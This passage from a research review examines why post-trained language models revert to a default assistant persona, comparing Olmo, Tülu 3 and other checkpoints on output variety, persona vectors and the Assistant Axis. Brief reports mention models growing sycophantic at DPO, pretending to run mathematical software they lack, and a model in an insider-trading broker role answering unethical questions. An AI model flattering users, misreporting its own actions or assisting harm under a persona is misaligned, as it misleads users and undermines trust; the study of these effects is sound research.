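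The filter is weaker than a direct preference for the assistant's voice, because it completely removes only a style that never solves the problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time in the persona's voice and 90% of the time in the assistant's. As β shrinks, the filter multiplies the persona's odds by a number that approaches 0.6/0.9, so a persona that starts with a 60% share keeps at least 50% however hard the optimization.

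Characters who are supposed to make mistakes fare much worse. If a weak student's voice solves the problem only 5% of the time, the persona's share falls from 60% to about 8%. The answers that remain in that voice are also out of character, because the ideal solution removes wrong answers in every style. At β = 0.1, a persona that was right 5% of the time becomes right 99.9% of the time. This rise in accuracy doesn't depend on separating style from reasoning. It is consistent with Dong and colleagues' tests, in which a supposedly weak student still solved 91% of problems, although ordinary training on correct solutions could have the same effect.

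Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning mix in real models, and they present the filter as one mechanism among others. Their comparison of finished models gives it only weak support. They asked two models to answer math problems as a kindergartener, and a judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's performance in 50% of comparisons and Qwen3 32B's in 33%. Qwen3 32B went through RLVR and the Llama model did not, but they also differ in size, data and nearly everything else. Like the other prompt-by-prompt results, the filter predicts nothing definite about persona prompts when training includes none, which is partly why Oh and colleagues propose adding them to RLVR.

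### Contrasting predictions

In their pure forms, the two explanations predict different results in specific experiments, though few researchers would defend either form. The table compares both with the combined account that the ideal solution suggests, in which optimization strength amplifies a tilt from the data or the reward. In the table, "more voices" means examples in which the prompt requests the voice.

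The closest real case of reinforcement learning without assistant demonstrations is RL-Zero, a group of Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which Karouzos and colleagues include in their comparison. Even these models have probably seen some examples of assistant behavior, because the web text that base models learn from probably includes conversations with chatbots.

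| Change in training | Strength alone | Homogeneity alone | Strength amplifies a tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps on the same data | More reversion, whatever the data contain | More reversion on single-voice data, levelling off once the model matches them | More reversion if the data or reward favour the assistant, less if they favour the requested persona |
| More voices at the same strength | Little change | Less reversion | Less reversion, unless the reward still favours the assistant |
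| Reinforcement learning without assistant demonstrations | One voice comes to dominate and personas weaken, but the winner need not be the assistant | No new pull towards the assistant | Personas weaken only where they start behind or earn less reward, as with characters who can't solve the problems |

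## Released checkpoints compared: at which stage output variety is lost

Testing these predictions requires checkpoints from partway through training, and most developers release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI is the main exception. It made fully open releases of Olmo 3 and the previous generation, Olmo 2, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. It also released the post-training data and stage checkpoints for Tülu 3, a set of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers can therefore give the same prompt to the base model and to the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, then look up the examples that each stage used. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 for this reason, along with Apertus, a Swiss model with similar releases.

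Most of this research measures output variety, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. This is an indirect measure of persona fidelity. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model could give 16 nearly identical answers to a plain question and still play Lestat well.

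### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. The 15 tasks included summarizing news, writing code, solving math problems, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Each model answered each prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings. The researchers removed Think's written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

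Their main measure converts each answer into a vector e that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity over all pairs of answers. For K answers,

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs i < j.

D is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and approaches 1 as they have less in common. Its average fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model and 0.11 in Instruct. A related measure, the estimated number of distinct answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

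The table shows each stage's change as a share of the base model's variety. The rows for chat-like tasks average the study's scores on the five tasks that involve instructions, stories, contested topics or requests from real users.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Think, chat-like tasks | −57% | −5% | +5% | 43% |
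| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Instruct, chat-like tasks | −55% | −9% | −2% | 35% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7% | 93% |
| RL-Zero, chat-like tasks | none | none | −10% | 90% |

Over all 15 tasks, Think's loss of variety came almost entirely at SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, because two reasoning models wrote Think's SFT answers and Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. On the five chat-like tasks, however, the two lines lost nearly the same amount at SFT overall, and Instruct lost more on two of them, so the scores don't quite support their description of Think's greater SFT loss as uniform across tasks.

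Most of the contrast between Instruct and Think comes from summaries, mathematics and questions about code. For news summaries, D fell from 0.28 to 0.22 at Instruct's SFT stage and to 0.08 at DPO, whereas Think reached 0.08 at SFT. Chat-like tasks are the better guide to reversion because users mostly want personas in conversation. On those tasks, SFT removed most of the variety in both lines.

To test whether Think's answers are alike only because the model reasons before it answers, Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip the reasoning. Variety hardly rose on most tasks, which suggests that the narrowing is in the models' weights rather than in the format. The study's conclusion does not account for an exception in summaries of Reddit posts, where D in the finished Think model doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Some of that increase may reflect poor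 writing, because the quality of the model's news summaries dropped sharply without the reasoning.

### Data or amount of training

The Olmo 3 results could also reflect differences in the published training settings. Think had far more training at SFT, and Instruct had a much higher learning rate at DPO. Each line lost more variety than the other at the stage where it was trained harder, as the optimization strength explanation predicts. Karouzos and colleagues offer another explanation for Think's small loss at DPO, that SFT had left little variety to lose. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

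The best evidence that the training data matters comes from Instruct, which was trained from the Think model after its SFT. That Think model had 38% of the base model's variety, and further training on Instruct's data raised this to 62%, so more training does not always narrow a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues report a median recovery of 40% of the lost variety and attribute it to the wider range of sources, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. On the chat-like tasks, however, variety rose only from 43% to 45%, so there is little sign that the new data restored variety in conversation.

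The two lines ended with similar variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model's variety falls, but not how low it ends up. They think raising that final level will probably require a different algorithm, such as one that directly penalizes low variety. This conclusion is more cautious than their abstract, where they say that data composition determines the collapse.

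Both lines end with similarly low output variety, but this is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect because the study has no run that changes the algorithm while keeping the data. The two lines share an SFT stage, a pool of DPO prompts and a reinforcement learning method, any of which could explain the similarity. Removing the KL penalty is one suggested remedy, but both lines' reinforcement learning stages already omit it, and those stages changed variety by only four or five points.

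Some of the lost variety was also of no use to users, because a base model gives many wrong answers, which differ from each other and from the right one. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on six tasks using only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the fall in variety remained.

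#### Reinforcement learning without SFT

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's answers alike. Two of the six models trained for more steps than the others and kept at least as much variety. On everyday instructions, the standard model trained on code kept 56%, while the code model trained for longer kept 98%. If the number of steps alone caused the narrowing, the model trained for longer should have kept less. The longer runs belong to a later release, Olmo 3.1, so the number of steps may not be the only difference.

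RL-Zero may have kept the base model's variety because it still behaved much like the base model. The RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only half the time. These results are weak evidence of what happens when reinforcement learning changes a model a lot.

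The individual scores also show signs of narrowing. On everyday instructions, three of the four standard RL-Zero models, including the one trained on a general mix of prompts, kept only about half of the base model's variety. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school mathematics problems, where the reward favours one dominant way to a correct answer. This fits the account in which optimization amplifies a preference that comes from the reward or the data. The averages can therefore hide a large effect of reinforcement learning on particular tasks.

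### Content and voice

D compares what answers mean, but a voice is largely how a speaker phrases things. Variety in meaning can fall while variety in wording rises, as happened in Think's stories. Between the base model and the finished one, D fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of measure matches human judgement in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and, separately, in form. Similarity scores from an embedding model, the type of model that produces the vectors in D, correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and at 0.14 with the ratings of form, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. People judged form mainly by features such as lists, headers and length. A large fall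 in D is therefore compatible with almost any change in voice.

Qiu and colleagues then compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each stage, using 25 measures. Each model's characteristic ways of opening a reply, closing it and dividing it with headers became pronounced at SFT. Later stages strengthened some differences between the models and weakened others. Meanwhile, the two models' answers continued to converge in content, and the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning.

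This suggests that the default assistant acquires much of its recognisable manner at SFT, while DPO does more to make the content of different models' answers similar. However, openings and headers are only a small part of a voice, and they don't measure stance or self-description. Both models come from the same institute, so they may converge more than models from separate developers would.

### Whether SFT or DPO does more

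Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the steepest loss of variety at DPO in storytelling and at SFT in reasoning. Olmo 2's SFT data are broad, as *OLMo-Detect* counts 939,344 prompts from many separate datasets in them. If narrow sources were the main reason for a large loss at SFT, Olmo 2 should lose relatively little variety at that stage.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety by how well a language model can guess the next answer after reading the others. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each Olmo 2 7B checkpoint and gave them one after another to a separate base model. If the answers are much alike, the tenth holds few surprises. Their score is

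C × a₁₀,

where a₁₀ is the surprise per byte of the tenth answer, averaged over different orderings of the ten. C measures how plausible each answer is by itself and keeps random text from counting as variety.

| Olmo 2 7B checkpoint | Everyday instructions | Prompts that invite varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

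SFT accounts for 76% of the total fall in output variety on everyday instructions and 63% on the other prompts. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and reinforcement learning adds at most 5%. The loss at SFT is large even though the data came from many sources, much as it was for Olmo 3 Instruct on chat-like tasks. Using more varied sources therefore doesn't seem to move the main loss to DPO, at least for this kind of prompt. It may not have made the assistant's voice more varied either, because many datasets can still contain the same kind of assistant.

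The size of the drop at SFT is less certain than its direction. The base model received each prompt as plain text, while the three later checkpoints received it in chat format, which may itself elicit the assistant persona. Some of the difference between base and SFT could therefore come from the format. This doesn't affect comparisons among the later checkpoints.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used the same plain format at every stage. They had checkpoints of Olmo 2 and Zephyr, another open 7-billion-parameter family, write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family. Olmo 2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per word fragment after SFT than before it, and 7.0% less surprising after DPO. For Zephyr, the drops were 24.9% and 24.0%. In both families, the whole drop occurred at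 SFT, even without a switch to chat format.

Nik Khah and Bahreini got a different result when they scored the stories with each family's own finished model and subtracted the base model's score. A negative difference means training made a story more familiar to the model. For Olmo 2, the difference was +0.434 for the base model's stories, −0.121 for those written after SFT and −0.567 for those written after DPO. By this measure, DPO had a substantial effect beyond that of SFT.

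Nik Khah and Bahreini consider the middle stages cleaner evidence than the two ends, because a model's own writing is always predictable to it and neither scoring model wrote the SFT or DPO stories. But the finished Olmo 2 model, whose own stories scored −0.581, differs little from the DPO checkpoint, so it was close to scoring its own work when it scored the DPO stories. The result may still mean that DPO gives a model family a more distinctive style that is no more predictable to models outside the family.

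Much of the disagreement over SFT and DPO therefore comes from the choice of task and measure. SFT causes the larger loss in the variety of answers to open-ended prompts, while DPO matters more for summaries, content shared between models and familiarity within a model family. Differences in data and training settings probably contribute too, but the released checkpoints don't show how much. Internal measurements may give another answer, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that undesirable traits are suppressed mainly at DPO.

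### Simulated survey respondents

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives more direct evidence on persona prompts by simulating opinion surveys. It used real responses to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including details such as age, country, religion and trust in others, and told the model to answer a survey question as that person. The test had 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

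Ziaei compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the real ones in each country. The ratio is

σᵣ = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the people's answers.

A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones, and 0 means that they all give the same answer. The model always chose its most probable answer, so the ratio depends on how much that answer changes with the persona description, not on random sampling. This makes it more relevant to research on personas than D.

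| Llama 3.1 70B to Tülu 3 | Correct answers | σᵣ, five Western countries | σᵣ, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model treated the two groups of countries alike. A gap between them appeared at SFT and persisted through the later stages. DPO slightly increased the spread in both groups, but the ratio should have fallen at that stage if DPO were generally what makes a model ignore personas.

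The overall fall at SFT is harder to interpret. The base model's respondents disagreed more than real people do, and its average error was larger than the later checkpoints', so some of the lost spread was noise. Ziaei also calculates that an ideal predictor, given only these descriptions and allowed one answer per person, would have an average ratio of about 0.31, because people with the same description often disagree but the predictor has to give them all the same answer. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model plays the respondents badly. Accuracy doesn't resolve the question either, because every checkpoint was less accurate than always giving the most common answer to each question, which is right 52.6% of the time.

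The gap between the groups is better evidence that post-training affects some personas more than others, but it also depends on the model. Various post-trained models from other developers showed a similar gap, while Qwen 3.5 9B had almost none. Ziaei suspects that the less familiar populations are rarer in pretraining data but did not measure this. The base model also received its prompts in a different format, as in the Olmo 2 study.

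For example, the survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. A version of Tülu 3 that Ziaei had further trained on survey answers gave 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents who faced the question, however they were described, and GPT-4o's answers showed the same lack of spread. The most common human answer is also 1, so this is partly a sensible guess, but none of the model's personas expressed a view that the assistant would reject.

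Ziaei's further training of Qwen 3.5 9B also gives some evidence about how training methods affect variety. All the runs drew on the same pool of respondents. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.68 with SFT and to 0.62 with DPO. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers close to the individual respondent's own left it at 0.70. In another run, the reward for an answer was the share of people in the respondent's country who had given it, and the ratio fell to 0.21. A model gets the highest reward in that run by always giving the most common answer. The same method of reinforcement learning had very different effects under the two rewards, as the account of an amplified tilt predicts.

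### Habits that begin in SFT data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines particular habits rather than overall variety. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, and each can contain accidental patterns that the model learns along with the intended lesson. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's SFT data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The finished model tends to write code when a request uses formal vocabulary, even if nobody asked for code.

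One of these habits is self-description, which is part of the default persona. About 220 of the roughly 940,000 SFT prompts, or around 0.02%, teach Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute made it. The model learned this and sometimes also claims that the institute made other companies' models. A trait's share of the training data is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

Murray and colleagues tracked three habits across the checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3: giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, omitting the usual introduction before Python code, and using a certain type of mathematical solution when a question had an elaborate framing. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no way to predict which would strengthen or weaken. The model's habit of pretending to run mathematical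 software it doesn't have also persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though it led to wrong answers.

This is a problem for any account in which later optimization simply overwrites what SFT taught. It also means that comparing stages shows where a trait changes most, which isn't necessarily where it originates. A trait that grows at DPO may still come from the SFT data, because DPO starts from the model SFT produced.

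Retraining models on changed data gives stronger evidence than comparing released checkpoints. Tülu 3 often ends two-part mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 of its training examples. Murray and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of those examples with and without the phrase. Models trained without the phrase never used it, and how often the others used it depended on the mixture. This fits the theory that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works by imitation.

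They did the same with a more harmful habit, denying true claims about inventions. Around 250 examples teach Tülu 3 to correct false claims, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also came to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples in which the model accepted a true claim. The second remedy is similar to adding persona-diverse data, because the added examples show the model when a behaviour should not apply. These experiments stopped at SFT, so they don't show whether the improvement would last through DPO and reinforcement learning.

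The comparison with personas is limited because these habits respond to context differently from the default assistant. Putting other exchanges before the question about inventions made the false denials less common, even when those exchanges were also examples of denial. Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra text makes the prompt less like the short questions in the training data. In the conversations with Lestat and the other characters, however, more text brought the default assistant back.

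## Measurements inside models: at which stage other personas weaken

When a chat model stops playing a character, training may have removed its ability to play that character or only made it less likely to use that ability. The model's answers don't show which happened, but researchers can test this by examining its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each layer computes about 4,000 of these numbers per token. A trait often corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases.

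To find the direction for rudeness, researchers record a model's activations while it answers questions under a prompt that asks for rudeness, and again under a prompt that asks for politeness. They average each set and subtract:

v = average activations when rude − average activations when polite.

The result, v, is a persona vector. Both sets use the same questions, so the effects of topic and language mostly cancel out. Researchers then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. If the answers turn rude without anyone asking for rudeness, v helps cause the trait rather than just correlating with it.

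### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this method to the default assistant persona. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. A judge model removed the answers in which the tested model had not taken on the role. They then averaged the activations for each role, and separately for answers given with no role. The Assistant Axis is the no-role average minus the mean of the averages for fully played roles.

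A separate analysis makes it unlikely that the axis is just an artefact of subtracting two averages, which always gives some direction. The team looked for the largest difference among the roles, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, this difference ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant lay very near the consultants' end.

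Steering along the axis changed how fully the models took on a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory in China had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, so it could produce a complete human character that the prompt alone had not brought out. Steering it even further away produced mystical, theatrical prose that had little to do with economists, so distance from the assistant does not measure how faithfully a model plays a persona. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona.

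To find out whether post-training creates the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. When the opening was about the speaker's character, steering also produced more words such as "friendly" and "helpful".

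In a summary of the study for general readers, Anthropic adds that the axes of base and finished models looked very similar. For Gemma, the comparison of the main differences among roles used text written by the finished model for both models, so the shared text may account for some of the similarity. The steering results are better evidence because the direction had a recognisable effect in models without post-training.

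Part of the default persona therefore exists before post-training, which neither explanation of reversion takes into account. A base model can already play a helpful professional, so post-training can strengthen that character from the first example. Pretraining on much the same web text may also explain why models from different developers revert to such similar characters. Both explanations could still hold, since single-voice data could select the helpful professional and harder optimization could make the selection more extreme. The study doesn't separate these effects because it has no measurements from the stages between the base model and the finished one.

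### Persona vectors through training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues measured four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of the Olmo 3 7B base model, then at the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages of its Instruct line.

A base model isn't trained to follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, who was cruel in one version and kind in the other. The model then continued sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. The researchers kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait and subtracted the averages as before. They steered with the formula

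h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the activations at one layer, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical size of the activations in the model being steered, and c sets the strength. At c = 0.5, the added push is half the typical size of the activations. Including μ allows a fairer comparison between checkpoints, because activations change in size during training.

The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may form even earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent sentences. Humour took much longer and was still weak at the end of pretraining. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction, but they still steered the finished Instruct model. In a control test on base checkpoints, the real vectors had three to ten times the effect of random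 directions of the same size.

Post-training therefore left these directions in place but changed how strongly they affected the model's answers. SFT weakened only the impolite vector, which fits the polite tone of the example answers, and strengthened the other three. DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and RLVR reduced the effects only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that most suppression happens at DPO, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 loses most of its output variety in chat-like tasks at SFT.

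The choice of traits could explain much of this difference. The researchers included evil and sycophancy because they matter for safety, and developers have good reason to penalize them in preference data. A drop at DPO may therefore mean that the model has learned to avoid harm, without any general pull towards the assistant persona. Other personas, such as a melancholy poet or a cheerful pirate, need not be harmful. Impoliteness is closer to what makes a voice recognisable, and it weakened at SFT, where the example answers contradict it most directly.

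Steering strength also differs from how reliably a model follows a persona prompt. The team measured this reliability in base models as a pass rate, the share of continuations that showed the trait when the prompt asked for it. Some checkpoints with low pass rates produced vectors that steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. For the post-trained checkpoints, the stage results cover only steering, so they don't show whether the model became less likely to play a character on request.

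The study of contrastive preference data found that Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement rose sharply at DPO, yet the sycophantic vector weakened at the same stage. Different test questions may explain part of this mismatch, and so may the way the vector's strength is measured. Strength is the steered score minus the unsteered score, so a model that already flatters users has less room to become more sycophantic.

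The base model and the SFT model are also hard to compare because the post-trained models answered in chat format and the researchers chose the steering strength for them separately. They suspect that the apparent rise in evil at SFT isn't a real change. For most traits, steering affected the finished Apertus model more than it affected Olmo 3, although evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on Apertus. The amount of suppression therefore depends on the training recipe, even when both recipes include preference training.

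### Whether DPO or its data causes the change

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) helps separate the DPO stage from the data it uses. It adapts the coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues ran on Claude so that the coin decides between a harmless task and a harmful one.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model showed almost no bias after SFT, then shifted sharply towards the harmless task during DPO. The Think model of the same size also went through DPO but showed no clear bias at any stage. Instruct's preference pairs compare chat answers, while Think's compare strong reasoning with weak reasoning. Nguyen therefore attributes the shift to preference data about the assistant's conduct, not to DPO itself.

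This supports the data explanation, though harder training could also have contributed if the larger models differ in DPO learning rate, as the 7-billion-parameter models do. The test also concerns harmlessness, so it is consistent with the idea that the weaker evil vector reflects learned harm avoidance.

Standard post-training doesn't train the model on the user's words, so a bias in predicting them also supports the idea that the assistant's traits spread beyond its own turns. Nguyen cites similar work on 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, in which SFT taught a model to recognise its own writing only on the assistant's turn and DPO extended this to other positions. If DPO spreads the assistant's traits in the same way, it could weaken a persona even while that persona's vector still works. The coin-flip test doesn't include assigned personas, so this remains a hypothesis.

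### Lost information and unused information

A working persona vector shows that a direction can still affect the answers, but a model might have information in its activations and fail to use it. Laubrock tested for this in *Represented but misread*, using a task unrelated to personas. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries).

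Laubrock compared each model's own answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. Laubrock scored both by sensitivity (d′), which is 0 at chance and negative when a model rates human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

The probes did far better than the models' own answers. For textbook summaries, the probes had a median d′ of 3.70, while the answers ranged from −0.49 to 1.64. Across all three kinds of text, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34. In models with released stages, most of the changes occurred at SFT. For textbook summaries, Olmo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then barely changed, and Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04. Olmo 3 Instruct was one of the exceptions, as its judgments of chat messages got worse only at DPO.

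Post-training can also make information easier for a model to use. For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes on the base version of Apertus distinguished true from false perfectly, but the model's answers tended to favour the false statements, with a d′ of −0.88. After SFT, the d′ of its answers rose to the maximum of 4.54.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and SFT versions of the same model halfway through the network. For textbook summaries, giving base Apertus the SFT version's activations for the text itself left its d′ at 0.43, while giving it those for the question and answer cue lowered its d′ to −0.42. By that depth, SFT had mainly changed how the model used the text when forming an answer.

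Post-training also changed the representation itself in some cases. In the lower layers of Apertus, activations for the text accounted for part of the difference. At one layer of Olmo 2, swapping only the activations for a negated statement transferred 82% of the improvement. Overall, the results are still evidence against widespread loss of information.

Laubrock also trained the base version of Olmo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of news texts. The judgments had correct labels in some runs and random labels in others. The table gives the d′ of the resulting models' answers.

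| Added training examples | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Judgments with correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Judgments with random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

The runs with correct and random labels used the same texts and training settings, so the labels explain the large difference between them. Correct labels for news made judgments of chat messages less accurate, because the features that marked AI writing in news often marked human writing in chats. Data can therefore determine which information a model uses, and what it learns in one setting can cause errors in another.

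However, the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline the official SFT caused. The official SFT used about 940,000 conversations and updated all the model's weights, whereas Laubrock used about 2% as many and trained only small add-on components. The larger effect may have come from particular examples missing from Laubrock's sample or from the greater amount of training, so optimization strength could still matter.

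Judging who wrote a text is very different from playing Lestat for 100 rounds, so these stage results don't show when a model starts to lose personas. They do show that a model can retain the information it needs without using it in its answers. A comparable test for personas would check whether a probe can still identify the assigned character after the model has begun to answer as the assistant. Xiang's measurements suggest that some of the information about the character would have faded in a long conversation, so a model could lose part of it and also fail to use the rest.

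### Selection between available personas

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how the assistant and an assigned character coexist in Gemma 3 4B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into separate features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The paper compares the default assistant with four assigned personas, including a janitor and a dog, and with characters in stories that the model wrote. The assigned personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, while the story characters lacked it. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

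Steering with any of four features in an early layer could make the model stop playing the character and return to the assistant persona. It then began, for example, to describe how it would play the character. Three of the four features also worked after the character had replied, but only when the steering covered at least part of the next user message. This suggests that the model's processing of a new request influences which persona answers it. Because the researchers used strong steering, the result shows that these features can cause a switch, but not that they cause reversion in ordinary conversations.

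A conversation in *The Assistant Axis* shows a similar switch without steering. When Qwen was prompted to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, its activations moved away from the assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for explanations and practical advice moved them back. Once the activations had returned to the assistant's usual range, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

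In the study's other conversations, which had no assigned role, the content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the current request than on where it was before. This would help explain why characters fade faster when users ask for recipes than when they ask about childhood.

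These findings suggest that reversion is a change in which persona the model selects, as the persona selection model would predict. Erasure of the other personas is a less likely cause. Single-voice training data easily explains such a change, because if one voice answers every request, the model can learn to use that voice in chat and still keep the others.

The evidence counts against the optimization-strength explanation only if that explanation claims that training destroys other voices. If strong optimization only makes a persona very unlikely, steering could still bring it out even if a prompt almost never did. To separate this effect from that of single-voice training data, researchers would have to measure how much steering or prompting it takes to bring out a persona in models trained on the same data for different lengths of time.

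## Controlled experiments that change the data or the algorithm alone

To separate the effects of data and optimization strength, researchers have to train models themselves and change one factor at a time. Several groups have tried this since 2025. They mostly measured political stances, reasoning biases and sycophancy in answers to ordinary prompts, not how long an assigned persona lasts. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about how training forms the default assistant, which has stances and habits as well as a tone.

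### What SFT data teach and what they leave alone

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same base models on two datasets. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 gives the answers. Alpaca is a set of short tasks that an older OpenAI model wrote and answered. The base models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, had 3 to 8 billion parameters. During training, the team repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

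Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the training data, since among examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. Much of what the model learned from WildChat was therefore GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer.

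Both runs used the same learning rate and went through their data three times. WildChat is more than five times larger than Alpaca, so its run took about 6,000 steps and Alpaca's about 1,100. The extra steps don't explain the difference, because the WildChat model's neutrality came within the margin of error of its peak after about 540 steps (9% of its run), about half the length of the Alpaca run.

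This is good evidence that the content of SFT data determines the default assistant's stance. It is weaker evidence about homogeneity, because the answers in each of the two datasets came from a single source, so the experiment doesn't compare one voice with many.

But SFT data don't determine everything. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on their own and each other's instruction datasets, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a choice changes when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

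Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The team measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a group's members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but the pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, so the result concerns the base model as a whole.

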